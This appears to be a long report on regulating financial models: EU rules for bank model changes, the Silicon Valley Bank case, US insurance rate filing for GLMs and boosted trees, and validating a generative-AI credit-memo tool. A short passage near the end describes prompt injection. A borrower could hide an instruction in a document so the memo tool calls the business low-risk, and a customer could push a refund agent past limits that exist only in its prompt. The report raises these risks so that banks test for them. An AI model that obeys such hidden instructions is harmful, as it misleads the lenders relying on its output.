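The floor does not affect changes that raise risk weights. The reform therefore helps most with repairs to models that were too optimistic, which supervisors should want quickly. The ECB intends to focus its investigations on higher risks and has not announced a deadline for the others, so a bank with a sound, uncontroversial model could wait a long time for its €31.2 million in capital relief.

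The reform also relies heavily on a bank's own validators or auditors, whose confirmation now gives the bank access to the fast route. If they are wrong, the floor limits the immediate fall in required capital to 2%, but it does nothing about bad loans made with the new ratings. KPMG, which advises banks on such applications, notes that a later investigation could force a bank to reverse a change already in use. It adds that without a clear definition of "sensitive cases", supervisors keep discretion over who may use the fast route.

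### A shorter list of material changes

The EBA wants fewer changes to need approval in the first place. Under the existing EU rules, which date from 2014, a change can be material because it appears on a long list or because it lowers the bank's risk-weighted exposure by enough. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) shortens the list and relies more on the numbers:

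| Fall in risk-weighted exposure | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5% of the whole group's credit exposure, or at least 15% of the exposure that the model covers | Get approval |
| At least 5% of the exposure that the model covers | Notify the supervisor two months before the change |
| Smaller, or a rise | Notify the supervisor afterwards, unless the type of change requires more |

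Some changes would need approval whatever their effect on capital. The EBA sorts models into simple linear ones, simple non-linear ones, and more complex ones such as random forests and neural networks. Moving from one class to another is always material. A bank that switched from a scorecard to boosted trees would therefore still need approval, but it might not need approval to replace the trees with a neural network later, because both are in the same class. Fundamental changes to the definition of default also need approval, as do changes in the kind of data the model learns from, such as a switch from the bank's own defaults to outside credit ratings.

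Under the draft, recalibration and retraining would mostly require notification rather than approval. Banks had been unsure whether refitting a model to newer data counted as a change under the 2014 rules. The EBA now says it does, even if only the data is new. Adding or removing a variable, or changing its weight, would need approval only if it fundamentally altered the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across rating grades. Each bank would define "fundamentally" for itself, although its validators would have to assess how it classified the change. This discretion is convenient for banks and is probably the weakest part of the draft.

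Banks may not divide a material change into smaller ones. Four successive changes that each cut a portfolio's risk-weighted exposure by 4% would all stay below the 5% threshold, but together they would cut it by 15.1%. The EBA expects banks to assess changes of the same nature, or made at the same time, as a single change. A bank may split a change that takes more than a year to introduce if it notifies the supervisor of a phased plan. It is less clear how this rule applies to yearly recalibrations that happen to lower capital each time.

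The EBA sent its draft standard to the European Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The draft has no legal force until the Commission adopts it and the Official Journal publishes it. Until then, the 2014 list still determines which changes are material. Banks can already use the ECB's faster procedure for changes on that list, because the procedure doesn't depend on the new standard.

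### Silicon Valley Bank

Both European reforms are strictest about changes that lower the measured risk. A US bank that failed in March 2023 shows why this is sensible, although its model involved neither machine learning nor capital requirements.

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies, which could withdraw them at any time, and invested much of the money in long-term bonds. These bonds lose value when interest rates rise. Banks estimate the overall effect of a rate rise with a model that also values the deposits, because low-interest deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, if customers leave them there. The result depends heavily on how long the modellers assume the deposits will stay.

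A simplified example shows how heavily. A bank has $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of its own capital, and interest rates rise by two percentage points. The bonds lose 5% of their value for each point, or $10 billion in total:

| Assumption about deposits | Gain on deposits | Net loss | Share of the bank's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stay (2% gain per point) | $3.6 billion | $6.4 billion | 64% |
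| Long stay (4% gain per point) | $7.2 billion | $2.8 billion | 28% |

If the board's limit is 30%, the longer assumption turns a serious breach into compliance without the sale of a single bond.

In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank lowered its measured interest-rate risk by assuming a longer life for its deposits, but its actual risk did not fall, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank had breached its own long-term limits on this risk on and off since 2017. It justified the new assumption with a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve considered the change poorly supported because the bank had little historical data, its deposits had grown very quickly, its customers were unusual, and rising rates tend to make deposits leave sooner. Over the same period, the bank also removed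 hedges that would have protected it against higher rates.

Supervisors issued a formal finding on the bank's interest-rate risk management in November 2022. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and the bank failed the next morning.

A new assumption that ends a breach may be justified, since the old one may have been too cautious. But the people who benefit from the change shouldn't decide whether to make it. The bank could have tested the assumption against actual withdrawals as its customers spent their cash during 2022. It could also have kept reporting the old measure beside the new one until independent reviewers had accepted the change, much as the ECB now withholds most of the capital relief until it has investigated. The directors would then have continued to see the breach, though they might not have acted on it, since the bank had been breaching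 its limits on and off for five years before anyone changed the model.

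## How the process differs for insurers

The lending bank can start using its boosted trees without showing them to any official, but a car insurer in much of the United States has to file its prices and supporting evidence with the insurance department of each state where it sells policies. People outside the company therefore examine the pricing model, often before any customer has paid a price based on it.

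Congress left insurance regulation to the states in 1945, and state regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft paper by the NAIC's Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force, describes the usual legal standard. Rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Excessive rates bring the insurer unreasonably high profits, and inadequate rates don't cover expected losses and expenses. Rates are unfairly discriminatory if the insurer charges similar risks different prices without an actuarial or other justification. An insurer that charges young drivers double meets this last test if they cost twice as much to insure, although some states ban certain factors, such as race, even where costs differ.

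### When the regulator sees the prices

States differ in whether the insurer or the regulator has to move first. The NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025) lists the rules by state and type of insurance. These are the common systems, with examples from summer 2025:

| System | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The insurer waits for approval, though in some states silence for long enough counts as a yes | California, car insurance (60 days) |
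| File and use | The insurer files and may then use the prices, sometimes after a waiting period | Michigan, car insurance (90 days) |
| Use and file | The insurer starts using the prices and files them soon afterwards | Illinois, car and home insurance (within 10 days) |
| No file | The insurer files nothing | Georgia, large commercial risks |

A car insurer in Florida may use its prices for up to 30 days before filing them, but must return the excess premium if the regulator then finds the prices excessive.

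In Kentucky, insurers in a competitive market can normally start using new prices for personal insurance before filing them, but they need prior approval if a change moves any policy's premium by more than 25% within 12 months. This is a particular problem for new models, which can change thousands of premiums by that much without changing the average.

### The customary pricing model

Most models behind car and home insurance prices are generalized linear models (GLMs), according to a 2020 NAIC white paper on predictive models, reprinted in the association's *Model Review Manual* (2025). A GLM has three parts. The first is a probability distribution for the outcome the insurer wants to predict, often a Poisson distribution for the number of claims and a gamma distribution for their size. The second is a weighted sum of the customer's characteristics, as in the bank's scorecard. The third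 is a link function, which connects that sum to the expected outcome.

The scorecard's logistic regression is itself a GLM, with the log-odds as its link. For prices, insurers usually choose the logarithm:

ln(μ) = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …

Here μ is the expected cost of a customer's claims. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

μ = e^b0 × e^(b1·x1) × e^(b2·x2) × …

The first term is a base price and each of the others is a multiplier. If x1 is 1 for drivers under 25 and 0 for everyone else, and b1 is 0.693, drivers under 25 pay twice as much as others who are otherwise the same. The insurer can put a 2.0 next to "under 25" in its rate manual, and anyone with the manual can work out a price. (The actual premium also includes expenses and profit.)

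### One rating factor, two ways

Suppose a car insurer has 100,000 customers and knows only whether each one is under 25 and whether they drive more than 15,000 miles a year. It fits a GLM and gets a base cost of $600, a multiplier of 2.0 for drivers under 25 and one of 1.2 for high mileage.

| Group | Customers | Average cost of claims | GLM's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over, low mileage | 60,000 | $630 | $600 | −$30 |
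| 25 or over, high mileage | 20,000 | $630 | $720 | +$90 |
| Under 25, low mileage | 10,000 | $1,020 | $1,200 | +$180 |
| Under 25, high mileage | 10,000 | $1,620 | $1,440 | −$180 |

The GLM gets the total right for each age group and each mileage group, but it is wrong in all four rows. In these data, mileage makes no difference for older drivers and a large difference for younger ones, but the GLM applies a single mileage multiplier to both, which falls between the two effects.

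A decision tree doesn't have this problem. It first splits drivers by age and estimates $630 for those 25 or older. It then splits the younger drivers by mileage and estimates $1,020 for those who drive little and $1,620 for those who drive a lot. Being under 25 therefore multiplies the estimated cost by 1.62 for people who drive little and by 2.57 for people who drive a lot, so the manual can't list a single number for "under 25".

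A competitor that prices the groups correctly can attract the young low-mileage drivers, whom the GLM overcharges by $180, and leave the first insurer with the young high-mileage drivers, whom the GLM undercharges by the same amount.

### What a filing has to show

The 2020 white paper dealt with GLMs, but some insurers had already moved on. Kloese (2021), in *Random Forest Models*, told regulators that the NAIC's reviewers had seen tree-based models and even neural networks, mostly for scoring images, without any guidance on how to assess them. The association adopted guidance on trees the following summer. The NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) lists what a regulator may want to know about random forests and boosted trees in car and home insurance, and sorts the items into four levels:

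| Level | When the regulator needs it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin | Number and depth of the trees; learning rate; a reason and a plot for each variable; documentation that lets someone reproduce any price |
| 2 | To continue with all but the most basic models | Five to ten sample customers with the model's output; steps taken against overfitting; effect on current customers' premiums |
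| 3 | If concerns remain | Correlations between the variables; effect of a small change in one characteristic |
| 4 | If serious concerns remain | Variables the insurer considered and rejected; a conversation with the modellers |

None of this is compulsory for every filing, and each state applies its own law. But the appendix gives reviewers some rules of thumb. It describes a tree depth of eight or more questions as "extremely high", a learning rate of 0.20 or less as common, and the model with fewer trees as better when two models have similar errors. The insurer should give a rational explanation for each variable's effect but doesn't have to prove causation.

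At Level 1, a reviewer also finds out whether the modellers looked at the validation data before they finished training. The lending bank sealed its test sample on its own initiative, but an insurer should expect the reviewer to ask about this. The list of rejected variables comes surprisingly late, given that the NAIC says it could help with concerns about data dredging, which is searching through so many variables that some look useful by luck. A regulator who is satisfied with the first three levels may never learn how many variables the insurer tried.

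According to the appendix, insurers should already have more than half of the listed information in their own records. About a quarter would take a little analysis, and another quarter would take more.

### Why multipliers are easier to file

The small tree above would be easy to file, but a realistic model might have 500 trees, each up to four questions deep, for a total of up to 7,500 questions and 8,000 end values. The NAIC accepts tree diagrams, if-else rules, or a table listing the prediction for every combination of characteristics. With 20 variables of five levels each, the table would have about 95 trillion rows, while a GLM would need 100 multipliers.

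Judging whether prices are fair is harder for the regulator than reproducing them, because a computer can run the if-else rules in an instant. A reviewer can compare a multiplier of 2.0 with what young drivers cost. Boosted trees have no such multiplier, so the reviewer has to rely on plots, which can mislead even in the two-variable example. A partial dependence plot for age averages over all customers, 70% of whom drive little, so it shows $630 for older drivers and $1,200 for younger ones, a ratio of 1.9 that is wrong for both mileage groups. The $1,200 is also below the young drivers' real average of $1,320, because half of them drive a lot.

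The appendix warns reviewers that partial dependence assumes the variables are independent. It also says that high correlation is less of a problem for trees than for GLMs. That is fair for prediction, but correlated variables misled the explanation tools in the Bank of England researchers' tests.

Reviewers also have more support for GLMs. Many insurance departments have no actuaries of their own, so NAIC staff review models free for states that ask. They don't recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and they don't test for disparate impact. According to a June 2025 draft of the manual, they would mostly limit their work to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least 10 states, and each state could have two initial reviews a month. The draft's checklist of what to submit covered only GLMs. The task force adopted the manual that autumn, according to the NAIC's *Meeting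 Summary Report* (2025), but minutes from the NAIC (2026) show that staff said in April the manual still needed information on other types of model.

### How insurers respond

An insurer can use machine learning to find a pattern and then file the pattern as a multiplier. In the example, the tree reveals that mileage matters only for young drivers. The insurer drops the general mileage factor and files this instead:

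| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Base cost | $630 |
| Under 25 | × 1.62 |
| Under 25 and over 15,000 miles | a further × 1.59 |

These three numbers reproduce all four groups' costs to within $3, and a customer could still work out the price by hand.

This works well when a few combinations account for most of the trees' advantage, but loses most of it when the advantage comes from hundreds of small effects. The combinations the search finds also need testing on new data, because forty variables make 780 pairs, and if none of them mattered, about 39 would still pass a conventional 5% significance test. The regulator sees a short table of multipliers and may not realise how many combinations the insurer searched through to produce it.

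There are other intermediate models. In spring 2023, the NAIC adopted guidance on generalized additive models, which replace straight lines with curves. Its *Appendix B-RGLM* (2024) covers regularized GLMs, including the lasso, which shrinks weak effects and sets many of them to zero. The lasso automates much of the choice of variables and still produces a table of multipliers.

An insurer can also buy a score that a regulator has already seen. Under the tree guidance, earlier approval of a component may shorten its review but doesn't guarantee another approval. Some states also separate the model filing from the rate filing. The *Predictive Modeling Checklist* from Arizona's insurance department (DIFI) tells insurers to file a new or modified model, including boosted trees, separately from the associated rates.

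Finally, insurers can use complex models where there is no price to file, such as in detecting fraudulent claims.

### Approval times and refusals

Home insurance has the best published figures on approval times. The Insurance Research Council's *Rate Regulation in Homeowners Insurance* (2025) compares filings from 2010 and 2024 across the country:

| | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average days from request to approval | 44 | 63 |
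| Filings that got less than the insurer requested | 22% | 33% |
| Filings that the insurer withdrew | 2.9% | 3.9% |

California was much slower, averaging 321 days in 2024, twice as long as in 2018, according to the council's press release (InsuranceNewsNet, *Regulatory Delays and Disparities Challenge the Homeowners Insurance Market*, 2025). California deems a filing approved after 60 days, or 180 in some circumstances, according to the NAIC's chart, so these limits evidently don't guarantee an insurer a quick answer.

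Insurers fund the council and want faster approvals, but the council took its data from the filings. The figures cover all home insurance filings, including simple requests to raise every price by 8%, which is a bigger limitation. Rebuilding costs and disaster losses rose sharply over the period, so regulators may have spent the extra time arguing about the size of increases rather than about models.

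No regulator appears to publish how many boosted-tree and GLM filings it accepts or refuses, and the NAIC keeps its staff's reviews confidential. The claim that regulators reject complex models therefore rests mostly on what insurers say and on individual cases.

According to NAIC minutes (2025), Pennsylvania refused to approve a plan that charged customers whose territory was "unknown" over 1,000% more than those in known territories. The regulator had to raise the issue three times before the insurer removed the factor. The lending bank's validators found a similar fault when their model kept scoring applicants with blank data, but in this case the regulator found it. We can learn little about complexity from this case, since a single multiplier can produce the same absurd price.

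A Nevada regulator told the NAIC's task force in May 2026 that a catastrophe model, which simulates disasters to estimate losses, had indicated large increases in wildfire insurance rates. The most destructive wildfire in the state's history had affected 29 homes. Some large insurers had initially proposed bigger increases in Nevada than in California, where he estimated the risk was 100 to 1,000 times higher. The model might still have been partly right, because history is a weak guide to rare disasters, but the insurers had to justify its output to a regulator with no stake in the increase.

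After approval, state examiners check whether insurers charge the prices they filed, and can require refunds or impose fines. If a programming error turned missing mileage into zero, a bank might call it a model error, but an insurer would also be charging prices it had never filed.

### Rules on insurers' use of AI

Rate filing covers prices, but insurers also use models to decide whom to insure, handle claims and target marketing. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI systems, which each state can issue as its own. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for their AI systems, with someone accountable, controls over data and testing, and checks on outside vendors. The bulletin states that existing law applies to decisions insurers make with AI, without adding new law, and describes what an examiner may ask to see.

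By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it (NAIC, 2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance instead.

Regulators are developing a common set of questions for examiners, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that it is neither a certificate nor a rating, and that states can use it in ordinary examinations or on its own. Twelve states began a trial in March 2026, and the NAIC aimed to adopt a final version at its autumn meeting. Trade groups heavily criticised the plan before the trial started, according to *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton). The NAIC still widened the trial in September, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks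 Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in November that the insurance department in California, one of the twelve states, was separately asking insurers how they use AI.

### Colorado's rules on unfair discrimination

Colorado goes furthest on discrimination. A 2021 state law covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit or shopping records, and models that rely on it. An insurer breaks the law if the data or model correlates with race or another protected characteristic and produces worse outcomes for the protected group than the underlying insurance costs can reasonably explain. Nobody has to prove intent. The CFPB removed this kind of effects-based test from its federal lending regulation in 2026.

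The state's first regulation under this law took effect for life insurers in November 2023. It requires a governance framework, with an inventory of the data and models, documented testing and reports to the regulator. Amendments that took effect on 15 October 2025 extended it to private car insurance and health insurance.

Deciding how to measure unfairness is harder. Under a draft testing rule that Colorado published in September 2023, life insurers would estimate each applicant's race from name and address, then compare approval rates after adjusting for facts such as age and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points would lead to further tests to find the variable responsible. If an insurer approved 84% of white applicants and 76% of Black applicants, but the adjustments reduced the gap from eight points to four, it could stop testing. The result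 can therefore depend on which facts the insurer may adjust for, some of which may themselves reflect past discrimination.

The draft doesn't appear to have become a final rule. The NAIC's May 2026 list includes the governance regulation and its amendments but no separate testing rule.

### Europe and Britain

EU law generally forbids member states from requiring advance approval of premium scales, so European insurers don't face the American kind of price review. A German car insurer, for example, could price with boosted trees without first sending the model to its supervisor.

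An insurer still has to control its models. On 6 August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision across the EU, published its *Opinion on AI governance and risk management*. The opinion covers AI systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The Act classes pricing and risk assessment for individuals' life and health insurance as high-risk, but not car and home insurance, so the opinion covers the latter two.

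EIOPA addressed its opinion on AI to national supervisors and based it on existing insurance law, so it adds no new duties. Insurers first assess how much harm each use of AI could do, then choose controls in proportion. The controls cover fairness, data, records, explanations, human oversight, accuracy and security. A model that sets prices for millions of drivers would need far more controls than one that sorts incoming post. EIOPA plans to review, two years after publication, how supervisors are applying the opinion.

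British insurers don't file their prices either, although since January 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority has banned them from charging renewing home and motor customers more than equivalent new ones. SS1/23 also appears to have no insurance counterpart. The PRA's SS1/24 sets expectations for insurers' internal capital models, but not for all the models an insurer uses. Canada will be stricter from May 2027, when Guideline E-23 starts to cover insurers' models in general.

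### Insurers' internal capital models

European insurers need permission for a model only when they use it to calculate required capital. Under Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurers, a firm must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. It can calculate the amount with a standard formula or, with its supervisor's approval, an internal model. The supervisor has six months to decide after receiving a complete application. Major changes to the model also need approval in advance, and the faster route that the ECB opened in October 2026 is only for banks. US insurers mostly calculate required capital with a formula from the NAIC, so few go through a similar approval process.

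The rules don't prescribe a modelling method, but the insurer has to show that its data and statistics are sound, explain where its profits and losses came from, validate the model regularly, and use it to run the business. The last requirement makes it harder to keep one model for the supervisor and another for real decisions.

Validation is harder than for the loan model because the outcome of interest almost never happens. Thirty years of data have only about a 14% chance of containing a one-in-200 year. Validators can't count such years the way the bank counts defaults, so they have to examine the model's assumptions and compare its results with those of other models.

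Machine learning can be easier to validate when an insurer uses it to speed up a calculation rather than to predict future events. Suppose a life insurer's full model takes 10 minutes to value all its policies in one economic scenario. Valuing them in 100,000 scenarios would take almost two years. The insurer can instead run 1,000 scenarios in a week, train a neural network to imitate the results, and use the network for the rest. Validators can then run the full model on new scenarios and compare its answers with the network's, without waiting for real outcomes. They should choose most of those scenarios from around the one-in-200 loss, because a network that is accurate on average but underestimates losses by 10% in the worst scenarios would leave the insurer short of capital.

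## Generative AI and agents, which the US guidance leaves out

Suppose the lending bank also lends to businesses, and its credit officers write 5,000 credit memos a year, each summarising a borrower's finances in a few pages and recommending a decision. The bank wants a language model to draft the memos. This would be generative AI, which produces new text, images or code. If the software could also take actions by itself, such as moving money, it would be agentic AI. SR 26-2 covers neither, although it covers boosted trees, which are much simpler.

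### The exclusion and the promised request for information

The Federal Reserve and OCC exclude these models in a footnote, and the only reason they give is that the models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The lending bank therefore can't assume the memo tool needs no controls, and it has to decide for itself which ones to use.

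The memo tool might have fallen outside the definition of a model anyway, because a model has to produce "quantitative estimates" and a memo is mostly text. But the footnote also excludes generative AI that does produce estimates, such as a language model that reads an application and returns a probability of default. The agencies define neither "generative" nor "agentic", so a bank could be tempted to relabel an awkward lending model to take it outside the guidance.

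Systems that combine generative AI with conventional models are harder to classify. If a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their incomes to the boosted trees, the guidance covers the trees but not the payslip reader. Validators still have to check the quality of the trees' inputs, so they would end up testing the payslip reader too. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) describes auditors following a similar chain from generative tools through credit models to a bank's loan-loss reserves.

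In April 2026 the OCC said that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk, and on generative and agentic AI in particular. A request for information is a public consultation that can lead to new guidance. Orrick (2026) noted in May that the OCC had repeated the plan, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still called the request "planned" in July. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

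Meanwhile, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners ask about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in every routine examination, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). State supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published AI questions and risk tiers for their examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

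### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its own examiners a guide, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title says nothing about how capable the technology is, because "Super Intelligence", or SI, is simply the current federal term for AI. The OCC notes that the guide is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers the others. It groups sixteen components under six pillars, which the lending bank could apply to its memo tool like this:

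| Pillar | What examiners consider | The memo tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Actions the system may take | Drafts memos from one borrower's file; contacts nobody |
| Risk | Consequences if its output or action is unfit | A bad loan, or a good borrower declined |
| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | An officer checks and signs every memo |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | Head of business lending |
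| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and keeps working | Officers write memos by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Officers grade a sample every quarter |

The OCC suggests that banks may classify these systems by their potential consequences, autonomy and degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

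Banks would rank these systems very differently under SR 26-2, which treats complexity as a source of risk and leaves out simple rule-based programs. Under the OCC's approach, the memo tool might need fewer controls than a 50-line program that refunds fees automatically, even though the tool uses a language model with billions of parameters. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors that banks may consider, including whether they can reverse a decision. For example, an officer can delete a bad draft, but a bank often can't recover a payment.

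The OCC says that the framework creates no expectations for banks and that banks are not expected to assess themselves with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners also should not treat super intelligence as a separate category of risk. If an examiner objects to a missing control, the bank can answer that nothing in the framework requires it. But examiners will probably ask about all sixteen of the framework's headings, and most banks will prepare answers.

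### Why the usual validation fits badly

The lending bank's validators began their review of the boosted trees with the development record. The development record for the memo tool belongs to the vendor. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a validation framework by seven Wells Fargo employees, points out that vendors share few details. It also describes testing the integrity of the training data as virtually impossible, because a large language model learns from petabytes of text.

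Not knowing what the model was trained on also makes it harder to set aside a test sample the model has never seen. If the bank tests the tool on a listed company's 2023 accounts, the model may have been trained on those accounts and on news about what happened to the company next. Files from private firms are safer test data, as are accounts published after the model's training ended.

The validators would next rerun the model and expect an identical result. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same file can produce two different memos. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, therefore treat each response as one draw from a distribution, which they estimate by running each task many times.

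The memo tool's output is also harder to score. The trees' predictions can be checked against whether each borrower defaulted, but a memo can have every figure right and still leave out a lawsuit. The memo tool also accepts any document in any wording, while the trees take 150 known variables. Garcia-Lorite and Merino conclude that nobody can test all the ways of expressing a task.

Finally, the vendor may update the model after the bank has approved it. The bank can ask the vendor to keep a fixed version available and then test that version on the memo tool's one task, although it will learn much less about this model than it knows about its tree-based models. Because the bank can do this test, I think the American Banker article seems too strong, at least for the memo tool, when it says that traditional validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for tools like these.

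### Whether anyone has to understand the model

Validators have traditionally asked whether a model's design makes sense, and nobody at the bank can answer that for a language model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that SHAP and LIME may still work on individual words, but that both methods are slow and can miss the meaning of a passage. Tracing each fact in a memo to its source can help explain one output. Explaining the whole model is much harder, and they suggest this may require a new definition of explainability.

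One response is to judge a model by what it does rather than require an understanding of its inner workings. SR 26-2 already goes partway towards this for conventional models by accepting comparisons with other models where theory is impractical. Banks also rely on credit officers without knowing how their brains work, by checking their decisions and limiting how much each one may lend.

The comparison with people is imperfect because a bank knows roughly which mistakes a tired or careless officer makes, but a language model's mistakes are harder to predict. A model could write 300 good memos and then misread a scanned table that any trainee would understand, and a test without such a table would not detect the problem.

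For the memo tool, the bank can avoid much of the problem by requiring a page reference for every figure and claim, so that the officer can check the memo without understanding the model. This doesn't work for an agent that sends a payment before anyone checks it. The bank can therefore judge a model by its behaviour when people can check the output before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, the bank has to restrict what the model can do.

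### Testing the memo tool

Bhattacharyya and colleagues keep the structure of the 2011 guidance but change the tests. They grade summaries on completeness, invented facts and fluency. For systems that retrieve documents and then write from them, they check whether the documents support each statement, whether the answer fits the question, and whether the system retrieved the right material.

The lending bank has the tool redraft last year's 5,000 memos and picks 300 at random. Two credit officers check each draft against the borrower's file. A draft fails if it contains a material error, meaning a wrong figure, an unsupported claim or an omission that could change the decision. Suppose 12 fail, or 4%. The standard error is:

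√(p·(1 − p) / n) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 300) ≈ 0.011

That suggests a margin of about 2.2 percentage points either way. With so few failures, the Wilson interval, a standard refinement, is more reliable. It gives these 95% ranges for an observed failure rate of 4%:

| Drafts graded | Failures | Range for the true failure rate | Officers' time, at one hour each per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% | 200 hours |
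| 300 | 12 | 2.3% to 6.9% | 600 hours |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3.0% to 5.4% | 2,000 hours |

If the bank had decided in advance to accept a failure rate of at most 5%, the tool's 4% would not be enough to pass, because the test can't rule out a rate of 6.9%. Even 1,000 drafts with the same failure rate would not rule out a rate above 5%, so the bank would do better to improve the tool. If seven of the 12 failures were wrong figures, an ordinary program could copy the figures from the accounts into the memo, and the language model would write only the text around them. The bank would then have to grade 300 different drafts, because it has already used the first 300 to improve the tool. If five of the new drafts failed, the range would be 0.7% to 3.8%, and the tool would pass because the whole range is below 5%.

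Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend that validators compare a generative model with simpler methods. They also suggest changing the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, such as adding misspellings or reordering the documents, and checking that the meaning of the output stays the same.

### Using a second model as the judge

Grading all 5,000 drafts by hand would take 10,000 hours, so the bank would like another language model to do it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe several automatic checks for invented facts. A program can check whether the source contradicts each claim, generate the text several times and look for inconsistencies, or write questions about the key facts and answer them independently. They insist that people still grade a sample, because the automatic score also has errors.

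Suppose the bank runs an automatic judge on the original 5,000 drafts and it flags 400, or 8%. In the 300 that the officers graded, its results were:

| | Officers found a material error | Officers found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the draft | 9 | 15 |
| Judge passed the draft | 3 | 273 |

The judge's failure rate of 8% is twice the officers' rate, mostly because of false alarms. The three misses are more worrying. Three in 276 is about 1.1%, with a range of 0.4% to 3.1%, so between about 17 and 145 of the 4,600 drafts that the judge passed contain a material error. The judge is useful for deciding which drafts an officer should read most carefully, but it can't replace the officer.

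### Detecting a change in the vendor's model

Because a language model's answers vary anyway, a changed answer to one of the bank's monthly test cases doesn't prove that the vendor has updated the model. The bank has to compare distributions instead. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use total variation distance, among other measures:

D = ½ · Σ |p − q|

Here p and q are the shares of runs that give each answer before and after. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets of answers don't overlap at all. Suppose the bank has the tool draft a memo on one borderline borrower 200 times before a suspected update and 200 times afterwards:

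| Recommendation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 140 | 110 |
| Refer to the credit committee | 50 | 65 |
| Decline | 10 | 25 |

The shares moved by 15, 7.5 and 7.5 percentage points, so D is 0.15. Chance alone would make two batches from an unchanged model differ by about 0.04 on average. A gap as large as 0.15 would be rare, so the model has almost certainly changed.

The first column shows a bigger problem, which is that even before any update, the tool recommended approving the same borrower 140 times and declining it 10 times. The bank should probably leave recommendations to the credit officer. That would also make it easier to give a declined business accurate reasons, because the officer can say what they were.

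### Limits on actions, logs and human review

Testing can easily miss rare failures. If none of 300 drafts reveals another customer's data, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 50 memos a year. Garcia-Lorite and Merino give the same warning about rare events in general. The bank can address the risk of such leaks by giving the tool access to only one borrower's file at a time.

Limits matter even more for agents. Suppose a customer service agent may refund late fees of up to $40 and make no more than 250 refunds a day. If the payment system enforces both limits, the agent can't refund more than $10,000 a day. But a customer may be able to get the agent to exceed limits that appear only in its instructions. A borrower could also hide an instruction in a document to make the memo tool describe the business as low-risk, so the bank should test for that too.

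The framework by Bhattacharyya and colleagues is less helpful for agents because its human review control keeps a model's output out of automated workflows, which would rule out most agents. The OCC's framework allows either a human in the loop, who approves each output before use, or a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. One person might approve 250 refunds a day but not 25,000, and at that volume a person on the loop would also need automatic alarms.

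The bank should test its human reviewers as well as the tool. It could plant material errors in 100 drafts and see how many the officers catch. If they catch 70, and 1.7% of 5,000 drafts contain a material error, about 25 flawed memos a year would get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often officers make mistakes when they write memos themselves. If 3% of last year's signed memos had a material error, that was 150. (Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the 25 is probably a little optimistic.)

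To make these checks possible, the bank needs to log each memo's source documents, the instructions to the model, the model's version, the draft and the officer's edits. If a fault turns up later, the bank can then find every memo it affected. The edits can also warn of a problem. If the share of drafts that officers sign unchanged rises from 20% to 70%, either the drafts have improved or the officers have stopped reading them. The bank can find out which by running another round of planted errors.

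### What banks do

Risk.net's 44-bank study, *Model Risk Benchmarking*, found that bank practice is patchy on most of this. Most of the banks have set up AI governance committees, and banks are building AI governance in parallel with model risk management, but ownership is fragmented. The memo tool could go untested if the model risk team and the AI committee each assume that the other has tested it.

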